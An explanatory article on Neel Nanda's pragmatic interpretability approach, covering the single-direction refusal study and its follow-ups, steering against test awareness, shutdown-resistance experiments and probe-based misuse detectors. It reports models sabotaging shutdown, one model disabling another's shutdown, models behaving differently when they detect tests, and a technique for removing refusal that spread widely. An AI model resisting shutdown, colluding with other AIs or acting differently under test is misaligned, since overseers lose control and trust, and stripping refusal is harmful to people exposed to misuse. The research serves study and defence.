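# Neel Nanda's case for simple interpretability methods on important model behaviours

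## What Nanda argues and how he came to it

Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a model's behaviour through its weights, the numbers set during training, and its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. Many people in the field have hoped to explain a network's computation completely or nearly so, an aim called ambitious reverse-engineering. Nanda once shared that hope, but he now argues that interpretability researchers should study behaviours that matter in real models, start with the simplest methods, and judge their success by objective tasks. He calls this approach pragmatic interpretability. Its purpose is to help ensure that things go well when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

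Nanda advises newcomers directly as a mentor at MATS, a non-profit that runs a funded twelve-week research fellowship in AI alignment, security and governance. He has worked with about 60 of its fellows, according to MATS's mentor page *Neel Nanda*. Several of the projects he cites in support of his approach began at MATS.

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, at each layer and word position. One can picture an activation as a point in a space with many dimensions. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space, a line along which the concept is more or less present. Nanda told the 80,000 Hours podcast that treating concepts as directions is an invaluable rule of thumb, though perhaps not a universal one.

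Several simple tools rely on directions. A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a concept, for instance whether a prompt asks for something harmful. Steering means adding or subtracting a vector in the activations to change what the model does. To get a vector for happiness, a researcher averages the activations on happy prompts and subtracts the average on sad ones. Steering then replaces each activation *a* with *a* + α*v*, where *v* is the vector and α sets the strength. In ablation, researchers remove a component from the activations to see what depended on it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a much more elaborate tool, a second network that learns to break activations into many concepts, few of them active at once. Reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, requires no access to the internals.

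### Three claims

Nanda makes three claims that are easy to confuse. He holds that researchers should choose behaviours that matter in real models. He also proposes a working rule, method minimalism, which is to start with the simplest method and add complexity only when it fails. Finally, he makes the empirical claim that simple methods often suffice. These claims are separate, since someone could apply method minimalism to an unimportant toy problem, or follow it faithfully and find that simple methods nearly always fail.

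The case for studying important behaviours rests largely on timing. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) point out that recent models recognise when someone is testing them, exploit flaws in how their work is scored, and do other worrying things that earlier models hardly did. Researchers can therefore study such behaviour directly instead of relying on artificial stand-ins, as they once had to. The team also wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the essay appeared, Nanda added that an insight can be true but useless, so it is not enough to test whether it is true.

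A more mundane reason for method minimalism is speed. Suppose a simple method takes *c* days and works with probability *p*, while an elaborate one takes *C* days. Trying the simple one first takes *c* + (1 − *p*)*C* days on average, so it saves time whenever *p* is greater than *c*/*C*. If the simple method takes three days and the elaborate one sixty, trying the simple one first saves time on average if its chance of success is above one in twenty. Each extra part of a method also adds another setting to tune and another place for bugs, and Nanda and colleagues find this burden heavy on frontier models, where experiments are slow and expensive. They think researchers, themselves included, neglect these considerations because they have a taste for fancy, intellectually satisfying techniques.

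The calculation only works if researchers can tell when the simple method has succeeded, and Nanda is pessimistic about their unaided judgement. Many explanations usually fit the same observations inside a network, and researchers easily grow attached to one. He told 80,000 Hours that he went into his own paper *A Toy Model of Universality* with a hypothesis and found what looked like good evidence for it, but follow-up work showed that he had missed important details. If a technique lets one team find a model's hidden goal faster than teams without it, he said, the technique has captured something real, even if its inventors have some details wrong. Objective tasks like this also give quick feedback, and he expects research with short feedback loops to progress faster per unit of effort, even if AGI is twenty years away.

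Nanda argues that simple methods often suffice because partial understanding is frequently enough. He and his colleagues picture a network as having some legible structure, which drives the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect performance. A crude tool that captures the legible structure can then be useful while most of the network remains unexplained. They cite the finding that a single direction governs refusal, and a case in which Anthropic steered its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a vector from one pair of prompts. The claim that simple methods often suffice is the most open to challenge of the three, since it depends on how often such cases occur. The team says its confidence comes from many projects taken together, which is harder for an outsider to check than any one of them.

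Nanda welcomes any method, however complex, that verifiably does better on an important task once standard methods have fallen short. He does not want ambitious reverse-engineering to stop. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes it as "one bet among several", and the recommendation is for the marginal researcher, the next person deciding what to work on. His team disagrees about how much undirected basic science the field should do, but it does ask that reverse-engineering be judged, like all other work, by whether it helps with tasks.

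### How his view changed

Nanda entered the field around 2020 or 2021, inspired by Chris Olah, later his boss at Anthropic, who had found individual neurons in image models that responded to curves or to pictures of Donald Trump. In early work of his own, Nanda studied a small network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, and worked out from its weights how it did the sums. The network used Fourier transforms and trigonometric identities, essentially turning numbers into angles and adding the angles. Nobody had designed that algorithm, and he had not expected to find it. He told 80,000 Hours that it had seemed possible for researchers to understand everything important in a model.

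At the end of 2022 he made a case for analysing toy language models with one to four layers, and released twelve of them for others to study. He argued that small models might contain mechanisms that recur in large ones, and might teach researchers how to reverse-engineer networks in general, though he acknowledged that real models are what people care about. His best example was induction heads, components that detect a repeated sequence and continue it. He and his colleagues had found them first in a two-layer model and then in every model they examined. Even so, he presented the claim that the lessons would carry over well enough as a guess, and he wanted researchers to test it.

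Nanda grew more pessimistic about ambitious work while his team was working on SAEs, which it did for most of 2024. MATS dates the change to the middle of that year. Nanda later said he had learned little in the first half of the year, when the team was improving scores for how well SAEs reconstruct activations. He learned more once the team tested what SAEs could do, and on many tasks the results were disappointing.

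By February 2025, Nanda was telling MATS applicants that he was less excited about SAEs than before and doubted they would be a complete solution. He wanted projects on reasoning models, on safety-relevant behaviours, and on tasks that can be defined without mentioning interpretability, where interpretability methods have to beat the alternatives in a fair comparison. He considered probes and steering vectors perfectly acceptable tools. He also still wanted work on fundamental questions, such as whether models represent every concept as a direction.

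That July he told Rob Wiblin, the podcast's host, that he had gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability would be an enormous deal to seeing "a high chance this is a medium big deal". In his August call for MATS applicants, he said he was now fairly pessimistic about complete reverse-engineering and held basic science to a higher bar, and he told candidates to start by doing the obvious thing.

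In September 2025 he advised newcomers to the field against some of the work that had made his name. He wrote that toy models of algorithmic tasks were a past fad, and gave his own modular addition research as the example. The field already knew that such models are sometimes interpretable, and he doubted that more specific findings would transfer to real models. He thought small refinements to SAEs were a fad near its end. He advised newcomers to spend no more than a month on the basics, then do throwaway projects of one to five days, then work in sprints of one or two weeks, dropping the project after each sprint unless it was going well. He also told them to remove each part of an elaborate method in turn and see whether anything breaks. For example, the designers of one technique for making models forget dangerous knowledge believed that it worked through a meaningful steering vector,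 but later researchers found that a random vector worked just as well if it was large enough to disrupt the model.

Nanda and his team published their essay on 1 December 2025, turning this advice into a general programme. By then he had reversed his 2022 estimate of how far lessons from small models carry over. He had wanted evidence on that point from the start.

Since then he has produced both applied work and new methods. ML Anthology's *Nanda, Neel* lists 2026 conference papers on models that recognise tests and on the analysis of written reasoning. Engels, a member of his team, reported that "extremely simple agents" can reliably find interesting differences in behaviour between models. Another post under Nanda's name refines a tool for reading a model's early layers. In October 2026 he publicly disagreed with Cammarata, whose *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers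 can now understand most neurons even in very large models, and that the outlook for the field is much better than Cammarata had feared. Nanda objected that this stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in Nanda's direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported that the team had shifted substantially over the past year from pursuing full understanding towards present-day safety work.

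### The procedure

A project in Nanda's style starts from a North Star, his term for the real goal the project is meant to advance. Suppose the goal is to stop future models from acting differently when tested. Nobody can experiment on future models, so the researcher chooses a proxy task, an objective task on today's models that tracks progress towards the North Star. The proxy task might be to suppress this behaviour in a current model that shows it. Nanda and colleagues suggest asking whether success on the task would persuade you that you had made progress on the goal. They also warn against pushing a proxy too hard. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss strategic deception entirely.

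The researcher then tries methods, starting with the easiest. These usually include prompting, steering, probing, reading the chain of thought, and forcing the first words of an answer (such as "My secret plan is") to see how the model continues. When Nanda's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down, it read the model's reasoning, changed the prompt to test what it found, and stopped because that had answered the question. Which methods are easy depends on the available tools and can change over time. In July 2025 Nanda guessed that the chain of thought would stay useful for another one to three years. By December 2026 Lindsey was reporting that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If the easy methods fail, the researcher works out why, builds something better, and compares it with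 the methods that failed.

Nanda allows projects to begin with curiosity and no task, but he sets a time limit. In his own team the limit is an ambitious two weeks, with a pause every few days to ask whether anything interesting has emerged. When the time is up, the researcher looks for a proxy task that the findings make possible. If there is none, Nanda thinks the project should end after at most one extension, also of fixed length.

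Validation can be as modest as correctly predicting the effect of an intervention. If one direction governs refusal, for example, ablating it should stop a model from refusing. The prediction should concern behaviour rather than the field's own concepts, because a vector that changes what the model does is stronger evidence than an SAE component with a plausible label. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin's MATS project on reasoning models took this approach. They compared a reasoning model word by word with the base model it was made from, and saw that the two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. They guessed that the base model could already backtrack but was bad at judging when to do so. To test this, they let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack.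 The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

A MATS project by Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang is an example of the version that starts from a task. When developers fine-tune a model (train it further on chosen examples), sometimes every example contains a misleading cue that they cannot realistically remove. For instance, a capable model might notice hints that it is in training. The project's North Star was to control what a model learns in such cases. For the proxy task, Casademunt and Juang tried to stop a model from learning a cue without changing the training data. Every example contained the cue, so nothing in the data distinguished it from the intended lesson.

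Several ideas failed, including ablating the unwanted concept from the gradients, which determine how training adjusts the weights. Casademunt and Juang also tried several datasets before settling on one. Ablating the unwanted concepts from the model's activations worked; this meant removing all the directions that corresponded to them. Among other things, it prevented emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model malicious in general. Nanda and colleagues call their account stylised, so the real events were presumably messier. The project is good evidence for working on a fixed task, which let the researchers discard attractive ideas quickly. It is weaker evidence that simple methods suffice, given how many attempts it took.

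### Which settings count as important

For exploratory work, Nanda and colleagues recommend what they call robustly useful settings, which resemble important aspects of future systems and look promising from several points of view. Their examples include the computation behind long chains of thought, deception and other concerning behaviour in deployed models, and whether models have goals or beliefs. They admit the category is fuzzy. They prefer settings that few people have explored, because easy discoveries are more likely there. One of Nanda's later posts proposes task gaming, in which a model takes actions that only appear to complete a task, as a strong candidate for a real misaligned tendency in current models.

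The team's recommended settings exclude toy models, tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small, and model organisms, which are models that researchers have trained to have some worrying property. The team says these are all so artificial that researchers may end up studying quirks that do not generalise. Yet the team recommends model organisms for proxy tasks in the same essay. In a favourite example, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a hidden goal into a model and asked other researchers, who did not know the goal, to find it.

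Part of the tension disappears when two uses of artificial models are separated. Someone who studies a model organism to learn how models work relies on it being typical. Testing a detection method requires knowing the right answer, which a planted goal provides, whereas nobody can be sure what the model was doing in a natural case of apparent deception. But an artificial model's quirks can also spoil a test. Nanda and colleagues concede that in the hidden-goal experiment the researchers received a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of the winning solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. A method that passes such a test by detecting how the goal was planted would be of little help with a goal that arose by itself. The team's answer is to hold projects on artificial models to a higher standard, with a convincing North Star and proxy task, and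 to keep checking whether the proxy still tracks the North Star. That leaves a good deal to the researcher's judgement, which objective tasks were supposed to keep in check.

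## The refusal study and what later work found

A chat model will normally apologise and decline if asked how to make a bomb. Developers train models to refuse such requests, and refusal is one of their main protections against misuse. It was also a good test for interpretability. Nearly every chat model refuses some requests, and many researchers had already tried to explain the behaviour or get round it, so nobody could say that a team had picked it because it was easy to explain.

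*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Andy Arditi and Aaquib Syed worked on the project at MATS in the winter of 2023–24, with Nanda as the main supervisor. Although Nanda now recommends trying simple methods first, the team began by looking for a refusal circuit, the set of neurons and other components that produce the behaviour. According to the early write-up, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the team found the rough outlines of a circuit but gained little insight from it. Nanda later called the single-direction experiment a fallback, which Arditi proposed based on partial results.

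### The method

For each model, the team subtracted the average activation on 128 harmless instructions from the average on 128 harmful ones. They computed this difference-in-means vector at many places in the model and kept the one that worked best on a separate set of prompts.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each activation has two numbers, and that harmful requests average (3, 1) and harmless ones (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), so the averages differ only in the first number. To remove this direction from an activation *x*, a researcher computes *x* − (*x*·*r*)*r*, where *r* is the difference vector scaled to length one, here (1, 0). An activation of (2.5, 0.8) becomes (0, 0.8). Adding the difference vector to the harmless average gives (3, 1), the harmful average.

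The team used these two operations to test whether the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal. If it is necessary, removing it should stop the model from refusing harmful requests. If it is sufficient, adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests.

### The results

Without any intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals. In Llama-3 8B, for example, the share of answers containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that a separate classifier judged safe fell from 97% to 15%. The two measures can differ because an answer can be harmless without being a refusal. For instance, one altered model, asked to prove that the Earth is flat, explained why it is round.

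Adding the direction made models refuse many of 100 harmless requests that they would normally answer. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list yoga's health benefits on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The team also checked that removing the direction did more than block certain phrases. Llama-3 8B could still write out a refusal sentence when asked, even with the direction removed.

The models kept most of their general ability. Excluding TruthfulQA, scores fell by less than one percentage point on average. All 13 models did worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues suggest that its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse to discuss. Qwen 7B also fell from 48.1% to 41.8% on school mathematics problems and by two points on a test of general knowledge, and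 Yi 34B had smaller losses on two other tests.

The Llama-2 models fitted the account less well, evidently because something besides the direction was also helping them refuse. On a second benchmark, with their default instructions in place, they gave harmful answers to only 4% to 23% of requests after the team removed the direction, compared with 78% to 84% for three Qwen models. Llama-2's default instructions tell it to avoid harmful content, but the same instructions made little difference when the team tried them on two of the Qwen models.

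The finding showed that safety training in open models is fragile, but Arditi and colleagues described the study as an existence proof and warned that the result might not extend to larger or proprietary models. They thought better ways of finding the direction probably existed, and they considered all their measures of coherence flawed. They also did not know whether the direction represented refusal or something else, such as harm or danger. In their early write-up, they called the work "far from a complete understanding" because they could not say how a model computes the direction from a request or turns it into a refusal.

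They did find two clues about the mechanism. The direction was already present in the four base models they examined, which had not yet had safety training, and harmful requests activated it there too. Safety training therefore seems to have repurposed an existing representation. The second clue comes from a single nonsense string, tested in one small model. The string made the model comply with harmful requests and also suppressed the direction, while random strings of the same length did not.

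### Does one direction explain refusal?

A direction that passes both tests controls the behaviour, but it may not be the only one that does. For example, a model might compute two signals, each 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and refuse whenever their sum exceeds 1.5. Removing either signal on a harmful request leaves a sum of 1, so the model complies. Adding 2 to either signal on a harmless request makes the model refuse. Each signal therefore passes both tests, even though it is only part of the mechanism.

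Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found something similar in real models. They started from a random direction, rather than averaging activations, and gradually adjusted it until it passed both tests and left the answers to harmless requests unchanged. They then searched for whole families of directions, and found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Such a cone contains every combination of a few perpendicular directions with no negative weights. Directions sampled from these cones generally controlled refusal, though they became less reliable as the number of dimensions grew, especially in smaller models.

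A cone alone does not prove that a model has several mechanisms. In the imaginary model, every direction between the two signals passes both tests, even though the decision depends on one sum. Wollschläger and colleagues considered whether directions were independent and found that removing one could weaken another later in the network, even when the two were perpendicular. They then looked for directions that do not affect each other in this way at any layer, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together stopped more refusals, and removing four or more worked better than removing the difference-in-means direction.

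This is good evidence that the original direction is not unique, but weaker evidence about how many separate mechanisms there are. Each further independent direction had less effect than the ones before. The researchers also trained all the directions towards the same example answers, which they had produced with the difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that these shared targets may have limited the search.

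The more elaborate search did bring a practical gain. Removing the direction it found stopped refusals about as well as removing the averaged one, but did about 40% less damage to TruthfulQA scores.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) investigated what the direction means. They compared activations at the last word of the user's request with those at the end of the prompt, after the formatting that signals the model's turn to answer. They paid special attention to the model's mistakes, the harmful requests it had accepted and the harmless ones it had refused. For these requests, activations at the end of the request grouped by whether it was harmful, while those at the end of the prompt grouped by whether the model went on to refuse.

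That pattern could also arise if the model had misjudged how harmful those requests were. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed an experiment in which the two explanations predict different answers. They gave the model a harmless request, asked whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Steering along a direction for harmfulness, taken from the end of the request, switched the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". In ordinary use, though, steering along either direction could make the model refuse a harmless request.

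So the direction that controls refusal seems mostly to represent the decision to refuse, while the model represents its judgement that a request is harmful separately. This helps explain how some jailbreaks (prompts written to get round refusal) work. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful. The separation also explains a discrepancy that Arditi and colleagues had noticed. Their nonsense string suppressed the refusal direction, whereas earlier researchers had found that such strings barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness.

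Models also refuse for reasons other than harm, such as lacking a capability or being asked a question too vague to answer. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were close to perpendicular.

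Steering with these directions had much the same effect on how often models refused. In Gemma 2 9B, each of the 11 directions raised the refusal rate above 90% on both harmful and harmless requests. Scores so near the maximum could hide differences, but the researchers saw the same trade-off at weaker settings. The clearest exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which hardly changed how often Qwen refused. The wording of the refusals did vary. One direction made models stress that they were not human, another produced short expressions of confusion, and others brought out moral judgements.

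With the main safety direction removed, models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests they had declined for reasons other than safety. Joad and colleagues also tested the removal of each direction on a pool of refused requests. In 27 of the 33 combinations of direction and model, removal reversed fewer than a quarter of the refusals. They then computed one more direction from a mixture of all 11 kinds, and removing it reversed between 70% and 87%. This mixed direction is also a single difference-in-means vector, so the same simple method could capture much of what the safety direction missed when given more varied examples.

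Joad and colleagues used SAEs to see why different directions act alike. They found a core of components that many kinds of refusal share, and a long tail of components tied to particular topics or styles. On this account, each direction is a different mixture that includes the shared core. They could examine only two of the three models this way, because no suitable SAE existed for Qwen.

Simple methods have so far failed to control some refusals. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested how many directions are needed to control refusal reliably, both by adding and by removing them, in two small models, one Llama and one Qwen. For refusals that come from safety training, one direction was enough, and several different directions worked about equally well. They also told the models to refuse everything, including a harmless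 question about nuclear fission and fusion. Even five directions could not reliably control these refusals. Removing all five had little effect on Llama and made Qwen incoherent. Removing the safety direction barely affected these refusals.

The direction may also vary with language. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that the Belarusian direction closely matched the English one, while the Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba directions diverged substantially. The Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one, but the refusal signal in Bashkir peaked later in the network than the point where the researchers compared the two, which may account for some of the mismatch.

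Later work still supports the claim that a single direction can control whether a model refuses harmful requests, at least for English requests to the fairly small open models that most of this research has used. Wang and colleagues confirmed it more than two years after the original study. But there is strong evidence against the claim that this direction is the whole mechanism of refusal. Other directions also control refusal, models represent the judgement of harm separately, and refusals with other causes can depend on something else. Whether control without a full explanation is enough for safety work is a separate question.

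### Reception and influence

Some readers doubted from the start that the study had shown anything useful. Developers already knew that further training could undo refusal, and in the paper's own comparison, further training did this in Llama-3 8B as thoroughly as the new technique. These critics argued that if the technique was no better than the baseline, its success was no evidence that the underlying ideas were right.

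Nanda replied that the study was mainly interpretability work, not directly safety work. It was meant to test whether insights about a model's internals could be useful on a real task, and he claimed only a tentative success, smaller than he would have liked. Other defenders pointed out that the team had chosen an important behaviour in advance and then found something, which is harder than searching a model for anything that looks interpretable. That is a fair defence of the study as a test of whether directions are real. The result was less impressive by Nanda's later standard of beating the baseline, though the method had the advantage of being easy and needing few resources.

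That advantage mattered more than Nanda expected. He had thought publication harmless because anyone who wanted a model without refusals could already train one. He later acknowledged that he had underestimated the demand, and counted about 5,000 published models whose names indicate a version of the technique. He still believes such models would have existed anyway.

In the same retrospective, which appears beneath *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, Nanda called the paper probably one of the most influential he had supervised. It had more than 400 citations, had inspired at least some research in every frontier laboratory, and had drawn many people into the field. Its influence surprised him, because he thought it was already widely accepted that most concepts correspond to single directions. People often credit the paper with inventing steering vectors, but those came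 earlier. Nanda attributes its success partly to a compelling application. He doubts that it influenced his own turn to pragmatic interpretability much, though he thinks it fits that approach.

The study also prompted research on defences. One of Nanda's favourite follow-ups is a paper from Meta on protecting models against the technique. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, from their harmfulness representation. It classifies a request by the group its activations fall into. On harmful requests phrased persuasively to get past Qwen2, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model built to detect unsafe content. The harmfulness representation also remained largely unchanged after further training taught a model to accept harmful requests. *HARC* (2026) describes a training method that links the harmfulness and refusal directions, because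 jailbreaks work by suppressing them before the model starts to answer. It reports that this made models safer without reducing their general abilities.

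## Simple and sophisticated methods compared on other behaviours

The claim that simple methods often suffice depends on how well they work on behaviours other than refusal. Researchers have tried them on two worrying behaviours in frontier models, and have compared linear probes directly with SAEs at detecting harmful requests.

### Awareness of being tested

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic tested it in 100 invented scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. It never misbehaved, but more than 80% of the time it wrote that the situation looked like a test, so its good behaviour might have depended on detecting that.

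In Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, researchers steered the model away from 14 vectors that might represent awareness of being tested. Ten came from SAEs, including one for "fake or suspicious content" that had grown more active on test scenarios during training. The other four each came from a pair of short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

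Steering against any of the 14 vectors made the model mention testing less often. With most vectors, the model misbehaved in 0% to 5% of scenarios, and the highest rates were 8% to 9%.

According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the best vector came from a single pair of prompts, despite all the effort the field had put into SAEs. The system card does not rank the two kinds of vector. The experiment was not a fair comparison, because the researchers gave all the SAE vectors the same length, let the lengths of the others vary, and tuned the strengths by hand. In longer simulated conversations, one vector of each kind brought out several sorts of bad behaviour. It seems safe to conclude that the simple vectors did about as well as the SAE vectors.

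The main doubt is whether steering revealed misbehaviour or caused it. Suppose a vector is half awareness of testing and half ethical conduct. Subtracting it would remove both, so a model that behaves well in real use would start to misbehave. Anthropic could not rule this out, but thought it unlikely because the prompt pairs mention neither good nor bad conduct. Steering along ten random SAE vectors produced no misbehaviour, so an arbitrary disturbance is not enough to cause it. Steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning. In one steered run, the model deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, which is unusual when it misbehaves without steering.

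The 8% figure also depends on the choice of vector. It is the highest of 14 results, each from only 100 prompts, so chance has probably inflated it. Nanda and colleagues report that several vectors stopped all talk of testing without making the model resort to blackmail, so researchers can't identify the right vector by checking whether the model stops mentioning testing. Nor can they choose the vector that produces the most misbehaviour, since that would assume what they are trying to find out.

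The effect varied between tests and models. Misbehaviour rose from zero to a few percent in scenarios about sabotaging research, but stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. Hua points out in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that similar steering in Claude Opus 4.5 reduced talk of testing but had little effect on misbehaviour. Hua guesses that Opus relied less on thoughts of being tested as a reminder to behave well. The steering may also have been too weak, since Anthropic applied it only in the model's middle layer and some talk of testing remained.

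### Resistance to shutdown

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, had models solve mathematics problems and then warned them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* reports that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. One possible explanation was a drive for self-preservation.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes how Nanda's team tested that explanation on Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each version of the instructions 1,000 times. With the first version, the model went straight to the next problem, and so to its shutdown, in only 7% of runs. This figure exaggerates the model's resistance, because the team counted every other action as resistance, including handing in answers early. When the instructions warned the model that it might receive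 a shutdown message and must comply, it went straight to the next problem in 84% of runs.

The team then read the model's reasoning in the remaining runs. Each time, the model had written that it needed to finish its main task or at least save its progress. So the researchers added an instruction that allowing shutdown took priority over all other instructions, and compliance reached 100%, even when they told the model it would be wiped and replaced. The same wording worked on o3 and o4-mini. All three models also complied under the original instructions if the shutdown came after they had finished the problems.

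Palisade's stricter instructions reduced resistance to shutdown in most models but didn't end it, and Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97%, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. DeepMind tried Palisade's wording and confirmed that it worked less well than DeepMind's. But Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex programming models occasionally resisted even with DeepMind's wording. Nanda and colleagues could not examine these closed models, but speculate that they treat a shutdown script as a coding puzzle.

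A commenter on DeepMind's post objected that being shut down would obstruct almost any goal, so a model that resists shutdown to finish its task is reasoning just as safety researchers fear. The commenter argued that an explicit instruction can override this reasoning in one situation, but the model may reason the same way in others. A defender replied that instruction-following fully explains the results, so they aren't evidence of a general drive to survive, though they don't rule one out.

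The reply is right about this experiment, but the objection is a good reason not to generalise from it. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes later research in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled another AI model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the two had a history of friendly interaction. The prompts did not stress the importance of finishing a task. DeepMind's simple methods explained what Gemini 2.5 Pro did in one environment, but the team stopped before trying more elaborate methods, so it did not compare them with the simple ones.

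### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders

Methods can be compared more fairly on detecting harmful requests, because they can all be given the same data and scored the same way. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Nanda's team trained probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on new datasets and unfamiliar jailbreaks. Some of the harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous question. The team expected probes built on SAEs to generalise better to the new data, since a probe that uses a few clean concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

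The researchers scored each probe by the probability that it rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on its training data and 0.999 on the new data. A probe that used a single SAE component could not fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 components could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new data. The researchers also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations. These scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new data than the original probe, so the SAEs had evidently discarded relevant information.

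SAEs did help expose flaws in the training data. One of the best SAE components for separating the two training sets detected question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected such flaws before the comparison, which helped the linear probe too. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which Nanda co-wrote, found that simpler methods could also expose flaws in datasets, and that adding SAE probes to a collection of ordinary ones brought no consistent gain. The researchers had wanted SAEs to do better, but recall in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that early advantages kept disappearing once they tried hard to find a strong baseline. Nanda and colleagues do cite one study in which SAEs were better at detecting personal information, though not in English-only data.

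A near-perfect score in an experiment did not mean that the simplest probe was ready for use. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, again with Nanda among them, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their basic linear probe scored each token (a word or part of a word) and averaged the scores:

score = (1/*n*) Σ *w*·*x*ⱼ

Here *n* is the number of tokens, *x*ⱼ is the activation at token *j*, and *w* is the direction the probe learned. The average dilutes a short request inside a long document. If 100 of 900,000 tokens are harmful, they make up one nine-thousandth of the average. The probe missed 99% of attacks in long prompts.

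Taking the highest running average instead caught nearly all the long attacks, but a single odd passage could then set off a false alarm. The team's chosen probe passes each activation through a small neural network, computes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens, and uses the highest of these averages.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Overall weighted error |
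|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Chosen probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The overall error also covers other kinds of prompt, and weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The chosen probe's error was close to that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Using Flash only for the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain gave a lower error than using either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. The probe still missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories, and Flash missed 21%.

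Google DeepMind used these findings to put probes into Gemini. The project is a good example of method minimalism because the team found out why the simple method failed before building something better, but it is weaker evidence that the simplest method suffices.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic kept their probes linear but changed how they trained them. They averaged the scores of neighbouring tokens and focused training on the tokens that mattered most. A linear probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. The system used an eighth as much compute as a two-stage system without probes. It flagged only 0.05% of real traffic in a trial run, and no tester found a jailbreak that reliably extracted detailed answers to every forbidden question.

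Even a successful probe may only be detecting alarming words, which doesn't require the model's activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) therefore recommends comparing any new probe with a text-only classifier, on prompts whose wording does not reveal the answer.

### Discovering the unexpected

A researcher needs labelled examples to train a probe, and so has to know in advance what to look for. Nanda and colleagues still consider SAEs a powerful tool for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but they advise anyone with a clear target to build a dataset for it instead.

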